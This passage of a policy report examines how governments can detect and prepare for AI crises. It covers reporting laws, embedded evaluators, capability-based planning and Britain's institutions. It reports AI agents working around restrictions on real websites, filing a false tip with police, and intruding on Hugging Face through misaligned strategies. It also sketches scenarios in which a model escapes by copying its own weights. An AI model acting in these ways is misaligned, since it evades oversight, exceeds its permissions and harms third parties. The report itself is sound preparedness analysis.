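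People draw different conclusions from such figures. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In September, before METR published, the technology writer Ramez Naam had argued the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is between them. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research and thinks the resulting acceleration and its risks are less well understood, but still favours some preparation now.

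De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", so a minister who waits for proof may act late. Governments can instead watch for earlier signs, such as the share of research decisions that AI makes or the time between one internal model and the next, but the companies hold almost all of that information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

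AI companies have begun to give a few outside evaluators inside access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

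Embedded evaluators can see what outside testers cannot, including unreleased models, failed safety measures and how staff actually use AI. This makes them the best available source of information on recursive self-improvement.

The limits on publication matter most when the findings are valuable. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on Anthropic's research, then redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help others do it. But the redaction leaves readers unable to check the conclusion of an organisation that Salvaggio describes as having close ties to the industry it monitors.

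The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the evaluators' authority. A bank examiner works for the state and can demand records by law. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and a company that invites no one has no embedded evaluators. A government could solve part of the problem by arranging to receive the unredacted reports in confidence.

### What the law makes companies report

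The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does so. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice, which the main American developers have signed, sets one for each type of harm. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended definitions closely follow California's.

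| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same firms as in California |
| What counts as serious | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Close to California's definition |
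| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
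| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York has the shortest general deadline, but the EU has the largest penalty. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $300 million in Europe for an omission that would cost it $1 million in California. Of these texts, only the EU's code sets a separate deadline, five days, for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

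California sets a very high threshold for a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

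In California, large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This provision is better suited to early warning because the summaries can reach the state before an incident, although each company writes its own.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A hospital can quickly report an intruder in its network, but it usually doesn't know whether the intruder is an AI agent, or which one. The agent's developer may have logs that would show this, so a government needs reports from both victims and developers, and someone to match them.

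### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and the company's internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

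In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic probably had no duty to report the tip under any of the three laws. Nobody died or was injured, no infrastructure failed, and the police did not act on false information. If police in Europe had arrested someone because of a similar tip, the EU's test of fundamental rights might have applied. Even after an arrest, California's definition would have required an injury or a much larger danger. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would probably have led to the same result.

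The deadlines would have done little to shorten the delay either. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that one has occurred, so a company that takes two months to read its own logs misses no deadline in that time. The EU's law comes closest to dealing with this, because it also obliges developers to keep track of serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident does not cover a false tip that ends up in a spam folder.

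There is reason for a law to cover even a spam tip like this one, because it revealed that Anthropic had failed to notice for weeks that its model had acted on a police website. AISI had a similar failure in the same month and found it by monitoring the data leaving its systems. Gomez and colleagues' test for near misses would probably have produced an "alert" in Anthropic's case. Governments could add a second, lighter duty to report such events, with a short form and no publicity. This would create many more reports for someone to read, most of them trivial.

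### Intelligence

Intelligence services can gather information about groups that will not volunteer it, such as foreign laboratories and criminal gangs. Tests and reporting laws in Britain or California, for example, will not reveal what an unreleased Chinese model can do. An intelligence agency can intercept messages, recruit a source inside a company, or estimate the size of an AI project from its purchases of chips and electricity.

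However, AI is difficult for intelligence agencies to monitor. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't detect a new method that makes training ten times cheaper. A stolen model is hard to track because it fits on a few hard drives. Ministers also cannot easily publish secret evidence, so they may struggle to persuade another government, or their own public, that a warning is genuine.

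Agencies also publish forecasts. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects the threat from AI up to 2028, and the centre has told Britain to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years. In an earlier judgement, cited by Transformer, the centre was 95–100% confident that AI would make cybercrime more effective by 2027. That forecast was very likely to be right, but it was too broad for a hospital to act on. A forecast can justify a budget, but a minister deciding whether to disconnect a network needs more specific information.

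### What victims, staff and journalists notice

Some of the most important warnings of 2026 came from outside government. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion it had suffered, and the Financial Times reported on the model that Anthropic had withheld. Employees can also give warnings, and California's law protects certain staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger.

When systems fail, the public often has to guess why. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The failures came so close together that they drew attention to AI. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack, as the Associated Press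 reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

AI did play an indirect part, because organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found in their software, and hasty repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. An official who had treated the week's events as an AI attack might have ordered everyone to patch faster and caused more outages.

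A week or so later, Britain had an attack that officials did attribute to AI. It forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham told MPs that its "speed and nature" indicated the use of AI tools. He may well be right, but the investigation was still under way, and speed is a weak sign because ordinary automated tools are fast too. He also said the country had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of such a rise could come from victims and investigators looking harder for AI.

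### Missed warnings and false alarms

Any rule for raising an alarm can miss a real danger or trigger a false alarm. With the same evidence, a government can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

In a hypothetical year, AI-driven attacks cause 10 serious computer failures in a country's essential services, and ordinary faults cause 1,000. A sensitive rule that raises an alarm at any unusual pattern catches 9 of the attacks, but also raises false alarms for 100 of the faults. A strict rule that requires strong technical evidence of an AI agent raises only 10 false alarms, but catches just 6 of the attacks.

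| Rule | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |
| Sensitive, then a second check | 8 | 2 | 5 | 62% |

Under the sensitive rule, 11 of every 12 alarms are false. The rule is right about 90% of attacks and 90% of faults, but faults are so much more common that most alarms come from them. Ministers who have been called to meetings for so many false alarms may not come when an attack is real. If there were one attack in the year instead of 10, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real, and the crises that worry governments most happen less than once a year.

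Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the strict rule to the sensitive one catches 3 more attacks but adds 90 false alarms, so the sensitive rule is better if a missed attack does more than 30 times as much harm as a false alarm. If an alarm only means that an engineer phones a company and asks for its logs, missing almost any serious attack would do that much more harm. If it means grounding flights or accusing another state, the strict rule may be better.

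Adding a second check to the sensitive rule can catch more attacks than the strict rule, with fewer false alarms. Suppose investigators follow up all 109 alarms from the sensitive rule, and their check confirms 8 of the 9 attacks but wrongly confirms 5 of the 100 faults. The government then misses 2 attacks, compared with 4 under the strict rule, and has half as many false alarms. The check has to use different evidence from the first alarm, such as a developer's logs after a hospital's report. Two newspapers quoting the same official don't count as separate evidence. Because the check takes time, the first alarm should trigger steps that need little effort and are easy to reverse. In the November outages, that would have meant asking each company, before anyone spoke of an attack, what it had changed in its systems that week.

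## How can a government plan for AI crises it cannot predict?

Governments usually plan for emergencies by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how harmful each event would be, and spending most on the events that score high on both. This works well for floods, because there are decades of measurements, but badly for AI crises, because they have almost no track record and experts disagree enormously about them. An alternative is capability-based planning, in which a government works out what it would need to be able to do in many different crises, then prepares the responses that would help in most of them.

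### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Since 2010 Britain has based its five-yearly national security strategies on a ranking called the National Security Risk Assessment, as Blagden (2018) explains in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*. The government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register, which it last updated on 14 July 2026, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026).

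For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst version that is still plausible. They score its impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

Suppose officials ask two experts how likely a severe loss of control over AI is in the next five years. One says 1 in 10,000, which puts the risk in the lowest band. The other says 1 in 10, which puts it in the same band as the pandemic. Officials have no data to help them choose between these estimates, but their choice could decide whether anyone prepares.

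The assessment has also had rules for leaving risks out. According to an older description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needed to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year and be a credible possibility within two years. An attack could instead be included if there was evidence that someone intended to carry it out and was able to, and that Britain was vulnerable. Officials could leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it. Under the 2026 guide, they look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but still only two years ahead for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster.

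Mengesha and colleagues argue that a short horizon and a likelihood floor exclude the new, uncertain risks that AI creates. The horizon is a real problem, but the floor may matter less than they suggest. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that dozens of current and former American officials surveyed put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Even spread evenly over a century, a 10% chance is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 100 times the floor. These estimates are opinions, however, and a requirement for evidence is harder to meet when the event has never happened.

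In Britain, another obstacle is that the register covers "acute" risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it separately. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. When asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios of losing control of AI, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July 2026 guide still classes it that way. By contrast, China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

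The British approach covers much of the harm that AI could cause. The 2026 register has new entries for digital failures and for a cyberattack on data infrastructure, and the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how AI could make it worse. The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent cut the power, but the generator does nothing to stop an agent that is still breaking into substations.

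Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows how a plan can fail even when the forecast is roughly right. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the pandemic that came was also a respiratory disease. But planners preparing for influenza had not anticipated that people without symptoms could spread the disease, and Mengesha and colleagues blame this for an ineffective response. The 2017 register included an estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new disease other than influenza, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, but COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

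### Starting from what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning is already common in defence and homeland security. In 2007 the US government published a list of the capabilities it needed in an emergency, derived from 15 hypothetical disasters. Britain assessed 23 of its response capabilities in 2026. These efforts lack a broad set of AI scenarios, which Mengesha and colleagues want to add.

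They start with their four classes of severe threat. For each class, they choose three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations, and then look for a scenario that fits each one.

| Threat class | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands or many? Is the harm tangible or intangible? Has recursive self-improvement taken place? |
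| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person authorised to use the AI in this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological attack | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person authorised? Is the AI in few hands or many? |
| Cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the AI in few hands or many? Does it act without human approval? |

The researchers choose scenarios for variety, so nobody has to estimate which is most likely. Where several scenarios fit one combination, they keep the most severe. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

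The researchers then write each response capability as an action on a target, such as "cut off" and "computing power". They list 65 of these and judge each one against each scenario, using three yes-or-no tests, which they call gates, and two three-point scales:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need that the capability would meet. If it does not, the raters leave the other four judgements blank.
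- **Deployable:** a competent government could use the capability in time without having prepared it.
- **Necessary:** nothing else could realistically take its place, so the response fails without it.
- **Effectiveness:** 1 means the outcome would be no different from doing nothing, and 3 means the capability would change the course of the crisis on a main objective.
- **Side effects:** 1 means the action costs only money and effort. A 3 means that it does harm for years after it ends, or harms people who faced little of the original danger.

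A government can apply different rules to these ratings, depending on what it wants. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is applicable and is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Under the "load-bearing" rule, it counts if it is necessary and is rated at least 2 for effectiveness, however bad its side effects are. A capability's score under either rule is the share of all scenarios in which it counts.

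### Scoring one capability by hand

Take the power to cut off an AI system's rented computing, and five invented scenarios:

1. An unreleased model copies itself onto rented servers.
2. Over several weeks, criminals use a rented AI agent to attack hospitals.
3. A terrorist group designs a pathogen with a model on its own computer, and has already released it.
4. A faulty AI system gives dangerous instructions to power stations, and it shares a data centre with hospital records.
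5. An AI agent has spread to thousands of home computers and only a few rented ones.

| Scenario | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects | No-regret | Load-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Escaped model | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Hospital attacks | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 3. Pathogen | No | – | – | – | – | No | No |
| 4. Power stations | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
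| 5. Home computers | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 | No | No |

The power to shut down a data centre scores 2 out of 5 under both rules, but for different reasons. In the hospital case it is useful but replaceable, since the developer could close the criminals' accounts instead. In the power-station case nothing else would work, but a shutdown would also cut doctors off from records they need to treat patients. A government that buys only no-regret capabilities would have no effective response in the power-station case.

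Neither rule uses the deployable test, which shows whether the government has to prepare. The power applies in four scenarios, but a government could improvise it in only one, so officials would need to arrange it beforehand.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. They hold the resulting order "lightly". The pilot is more useful for demonstrating the method than for deciding which capabilities governments should acquire.

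A competent government could improvise few of the 13 capabilities, and it would be least prepared for loss of control. The pilot measured the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparation. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, which existing institutions can partly handle.

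Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If that is right, a government that builds most of them may gain very little. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would work is 28% (0.9^12). At 99% reliability, it is 89%. Real responses probably depend less on every capability working, because officials find substitutes that raters did not think of.

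Coordination came first under most rules, because mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries help in many kinds of crisis and do little damage. But under a "decisive-only" rule, which requires an effectiveness of 3 and side effects of no more than 2, mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios. Cutting off a model's deployment (the services through which people use it) came first with 32%, so a crisis team needs someone who can stop the model as well as the ability to bring the right people together.

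Mengesha and colleagues find it promising that most of their rules agree, because a government could then start work before deciding how much risk it will accept. But four of the five rules require an effectiveness of only 2, and the one that requires 3 produces a different order. Most of the rules may therefore agree partly because they are similar.

Governments still have a good case for starting with coordination, because it costs little. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which contacts they already have at AI developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built such networks only after each crisis had begun.

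### The model that copies itself

A government can find out whether it could cope today if a model escaped and copied itself onto rented computers, as in Mengesha and colleagues' scenario, without knowing how likely such an escape is.

The developer might see a large amount of data leaving its network, and the cloud company might see a new customer rent hundreds of powerful chips with a stolen payment card. Officials wouldn't know about either unless somebody told them. A company may also be slow to realise what its own model has done, as Anthropic was with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

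It may also be unclear who is responsible for responding. According to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face reported the July 2026 intrusion to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. The police handle crimes, the national cyber agency handles intrusions, and an AI security institute would handle a model that its developer cannot control. Unless the government has already chosen one of them to lead, each may wait for the others to act, or they may give the companies conflicting instructions.

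The lead agency would need the power to obtain a cloud company's records and have particular machines shut down, and whether it has that power depends on each country's emergency law. It would also need to act fast. To judge timing, Mengesha and colleagues divide a scenario into points in time. At each point they ask whether the need has arisen, whether a government acting in good faith would know that it should act, and whether the action would reach its target. An invented timetable shows how this works:

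| Hour | What has happened | Is there a need? | Would the government know? | Can it reach the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model copies itself to a domestic cloud company | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | The developer notices and phones the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | There are more copies, all at the same company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | Copies are running at companies in two other countries | Yes | Yes | Only some |

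All three answers are first yes at hour 6, so the raters would judge how well a shutdown would work at that point and what side effects it would have. The situation gets worse after hour 12, so they would also ask whether an unprepared government could have acted by then. It would have six hours to choose a lead agency, find a legal power and reach somebody at the cloud company who can switch off the right machines. It would almost certainly fail, so shutdown is a capability to prepare in advance. The same power would do much less good if the developer noticed the problem only at hour 24.

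The response then depends on how much control the government can regain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict what an AI system could attack, which a government cannot do once copies of the system are running.

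### Deciding in advance when to act

Mengesha and colleagues' method shows a government what to prepare but not when to use it. Governments can use thresholds to decide when to act. In an "if-then commitment", an organisation decides in advance what it must do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. A test or an incident triggers the action, so nobody has to predict when the model will reach that level.

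The leading AI developers have adopted such commitments voluntarily. Their thresholds differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition also makes the commitments hard to keep. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. The condition is understandable, since a company that stops alone loses customers while others build the same thing, but it makes the commitment a much weaker public safeguard. A company's threshold also triggers only the company's own measures and doesn't oblige a minister or a cloud provider to act.

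The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found in July 2025 that states had no clear, agreed threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. When two OpenAI models beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, Britain's cyber centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If the government had made an if-then commitment, specifying in advance how it would respond to such a result, it would already have decided whether further action was required.

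A useful threshold has to be observable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey. Scheming would be an important warning, but experts could argue for weeks about whether it was happening, while they could agree much sooner that a copy of the model's weights was on a server where it should not be.

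For the escaped model, a government might set three thresholds. If a developer cannot account for every copy of a frontier model within two hours, the developer phones a duty officer. If anyone finds a copy on outside servers, the cloud company freezes the accounts involved. If copies reach another country, the duty officer informs the head of government and the other country. The first step is only a phone call, so the government can tolerate many false alarms at that stage.

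Cloud companies would need to agree to the second step before a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests that governments, cloud providers and their business customers jointly define "disaster level" thresholds for intervention. They would also agree on how an intervention ends, who pays for the damage and how to hold a government to account if it oversteps. A provider that knows it will not have to pay the whole cost of a mistaken shutdown is more likely to act within the hour.

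### Plans and drills

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In one, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of the system. In another, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, people use a freely downloadable model to make biological weapons. For each scenario, the paper traces how a warning would pass from the first person likely to notice it to the officials who could act.

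It found that the warning could get lost at every stage. President Biden's executive order required developers to report safety test results, but not a dangerous ability that an engineer noticed outside those tests. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research is a security matter. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers and a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. They also recommended written plans with clear triggers, flowcharts and the phone numbers of people at AI and cloud companies.

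Part of the study is out of date. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and evaluators now work inside some AI companies, though by invitation and not as government inspectors. The loss-of-control scenario is less dated. It starts with AI having already made one company's research two to three times as fast. METR estimated in 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is close to that starting point but far below the roughly tenfold speed-up at which the scenario's emergency begins.

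Somani and colleagues study only loss of control over AI. They found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to it or on the best warning signs. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices, and they want developers to write and practise escalation procedures.

These studies examine in more detail what officials would do in a particular emergency, while Mengesha and colleagues compare many emergencies to find out what to prepare first. A government needs both kinds of study. Wasil and colleagues also sketch a coup by an AI company and wars over AI, so it is unfair of Mengesha and colleagues to say that each earlier study covers only one type of threat.

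Drills can test whether a plan would work. When a state has never taken an action, rating it "deployable" is an informed guess, and a drill can replace part of that guess with evidence. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted to shut down the vehicles, robots and control systems that AI agents might have taken over, without shutting down everything else. Smith and colleagues report that the players did not know which systems were most at risk, what to unplug first or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Within two hours, the players concluded that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

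Officials could practise the same few actions, such as freezing a cloud account or checking a developer's logs, in a different scenario each time. Repeating one script would prepare them only for that script. A RAND study of how different professions deal with surprise found that actors and athletes can plan for almost anything that might go wrong, while people operating behind enemy lines cannot, so they practise a general way of responding. An AI crisis is probably more like operating behind enemy lines. Officials could also ring a cloud company without warning at three in the morning and time how long it takes to reach someone who can switch off a server.

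Officials then have to use the results of the drill to revise the plan. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, by Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, includes recording lessons and updating the plan among the steps that follow approval. If nobody answered a listed phone number during the drill, for example, officials can easily correct it the next morning.

### Whose scenarios?

The people who choose the scenarios also influence what the government prepares for. Of the 15 scenarios behind the American list of 2007, 12 involved terrorism, so the list favoured responses to terrorism. The same scenarios still shaped the list long after the threats had changed. Similarly, scenario writers who worry most about superintelligence might lead a government to prepare for shutting down rogue models and neglect an ordinary failure at a company that every bank relies on.

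Mengesha and colleagues reply that bias may be unavoidable, so planners should at least make it visible. Their method is to choose a set of questions first and then look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers. A planner inclined to think only about criminals must therefore also consider accidents, and one inclined to think only about outsiders must also consider people authorised to use the AI. Critics can see the questions and propose others.

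This guards well against leaving out awkward cases within a class, but not against missing a threat that fits none of the classes. The researchers' preference for severe scenarios also affects the result. They compared their collection with five possible worlds of 2030 that the British government had described. Every scenario could happen in at least two of these worlds, but only 14% fitted "Slow Burn", the lowest share for any of the five.

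Leaving out likelihoods doesn't make the method neutral, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. With about eight scenarios in each class, cyberattacks and seizures of power each count for roughly a quarter of the total, although cyberattacks happen every day. A government that disagrees can give the scenarios its own weights and see whether the ranking of capabilities changes. If coordination still comes first, ministers can start on it without settling the argument about likelihood. They could also ask a second team, with different views about AI, to choose its own scenarios and rate the same 65 capabilities. The capabilities that both teams rank highly would be the safest to fund first.

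## How is Britain organised to respond?

Britain has a respected institute for testing AI models, an experienced national cyber agency and a well-practised system for handling emergencies. Since July 2026, AI policy has also had a place in the prime minister's office. But Britain has no law written for frontier models, so ministers depend on companies' goodwill to see a model before release or have one withdrawn. It is also unclear who would lead the response if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

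### From taskforce to security institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. It brought researchers from AI companies and universities into government. During the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that would test frontier models, research their risks and share what it learned with other governments.

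Leading developers agreed at the summit that governments could test their models before release, but the agreement had no legal force. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for pre-release testing. The MPs asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused. News in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model suggests that the problem remains.

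In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had used "safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI, accidental or deliberate, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The renamed institute concentrated on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. It kept working on loss of control, a central concern of its letter to Burnham in November 2026. In 2025 the institute reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff.

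The institute is not a regulator. If it finds a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, it can warn ministers or publish its results, but the developer decides whether to release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee under Labour's Liam Byrne, points out that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that developers will give access to models before release or disclose incidents.

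The voluntary arrangement has advantages. A company may be franker with testers who cannot fine it, and some researchers would rather work for an institute than a regulator. Byrne's committee credits the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to demand a model and leave the testing to the institute. Companies might still become more guarded if they knew the regulator would see the results.

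### Who does what since July 2026

Soon after taking office, Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run the institute. The Cabinet Office took over the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and science went to the business department. Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

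| Body | Job | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and advises ministers | Cannot compel a company to share a model or delay its release |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Advises organisations on cyberattacks and helps to investigate serious ones | Is not a regulator |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre | Coordinates departments' response to cyberattacks | Covers government only |
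| AI Taskforce | Directs AI strategy and spreads AI through public services | Has a remit for growth and reform, not emergencies |
| AI Cabinet committee | Brings ministers together on AI, with the prime minister in the chair | Had no published members or terms when Burnham announced it |
| COBR | Coordinates ministers, officials and agencies in an emergency | Has no legal powers of its own |
| Business department | Looks after science and technology companies | Does not control the institute |

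The institute can now reach the prime minister quickly. Its letter reached Burnham on Sunday 29 November, and he read parts of it to MPs the next day. But the institute is in the same office as the AI Taskforce, which mainly directs and carries out the government's AI strategy but also promotes the use of AI across the public sector. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce answers to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). If the institute wanted to delay a model that the Taskforce was about to put into hospitals, both would have to persuade the same few people. Those people could settle the disagreement quickly, but the public might never hear about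 it.

COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, usually supports a "lead department", the one that handles the subject in ordinary times. The environment department leads on floods, for example. An escaped AI model has no obvious lead department. The technology department would have been the natural choice, but it no longer exists. The Cabinet Office might now have to lead the response while also running the meetings that coordinate it. The NCSC would have a strong claim to lead if the model was breaking into networks, although the institute would know more about the model itself.

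Burnham asked the new Cabinet committee both to unlock the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely. It could decide in advance which department would lead the response to an escaped model, which would be an easy first decision. Cabinet committees take decisions that bind the whole government, but they usually deal with policy over weeks or months, so COBR would presumably still manage the first hours of an emergency.

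Regulation is even more scattered. Many regulators each deal with some of AI's harms, but no single body coordinates them, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) points out.

Ministers also need advisers with no stake in AI companies, and they can be hard to find. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

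### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

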